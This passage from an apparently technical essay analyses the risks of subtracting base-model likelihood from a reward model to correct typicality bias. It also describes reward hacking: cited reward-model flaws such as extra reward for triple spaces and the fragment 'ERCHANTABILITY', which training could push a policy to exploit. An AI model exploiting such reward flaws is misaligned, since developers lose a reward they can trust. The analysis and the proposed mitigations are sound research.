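where α̂ is the estimated typicality weight. If α̂ is exactly right and the reference model is also the model that measures likelihood, training leaves equally good answers with the shares they had before. It does not make them equally common.

If α̂ is too high, the correction rewards unlikely text. Suppose raters have no bias, and the 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer reflects only that more likely answers are clearer. By the calculation used earlier for mode collapse, training with the correction would raise the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 − 0.57/(β · n) for answers of n tokens. With β = 0.1, the power is 0.97 for a 200-token answer, which is harmless. For one-token answers it is −4.7, which reverses their order of likelihood. Three equally good one-token answers with shares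 of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at about 1%, 13% and 86%.

Subtraction can reward incoherent text even if α̂ is right for ordinary answers. If a sensible answer averages −1 nat per token and a jumble of words averages −7, subtraction gives the jumble a bonus of 0.57 × 6, or about 3.4. The uncorrected reward model has to score the jumble at least that much lower to keep it from winning. It will usually do so for obvious nonsense, but training pushes the policy toward any incoherent text that it doesn't penalize enough.

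Subtracting base-model likelihood could make some reward-model errors worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit which found that the Skywork reward model used in their experiment gave extra reward for triple spaces between words. A base model would probably assign that spacing a very low likelihood, so subtracting likelihood would increase its reward. It would probably also increase the reward for "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a warranty disclaimer that Christian and colleagues found among another reward model's highest-scoring one-word answers.

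Capping the correction would reduce this risk. If the likelihood term were capped at one nat per token in any comparison, the bonus for strange text could not exceed 0.57, enough to win 64% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. A developer could also apply the correction only to answers that have passed a check for coherence. Verbalised sampling avoids the problem because it leaves the reward unchanged, but this also means it cannot make the reward more accurate.
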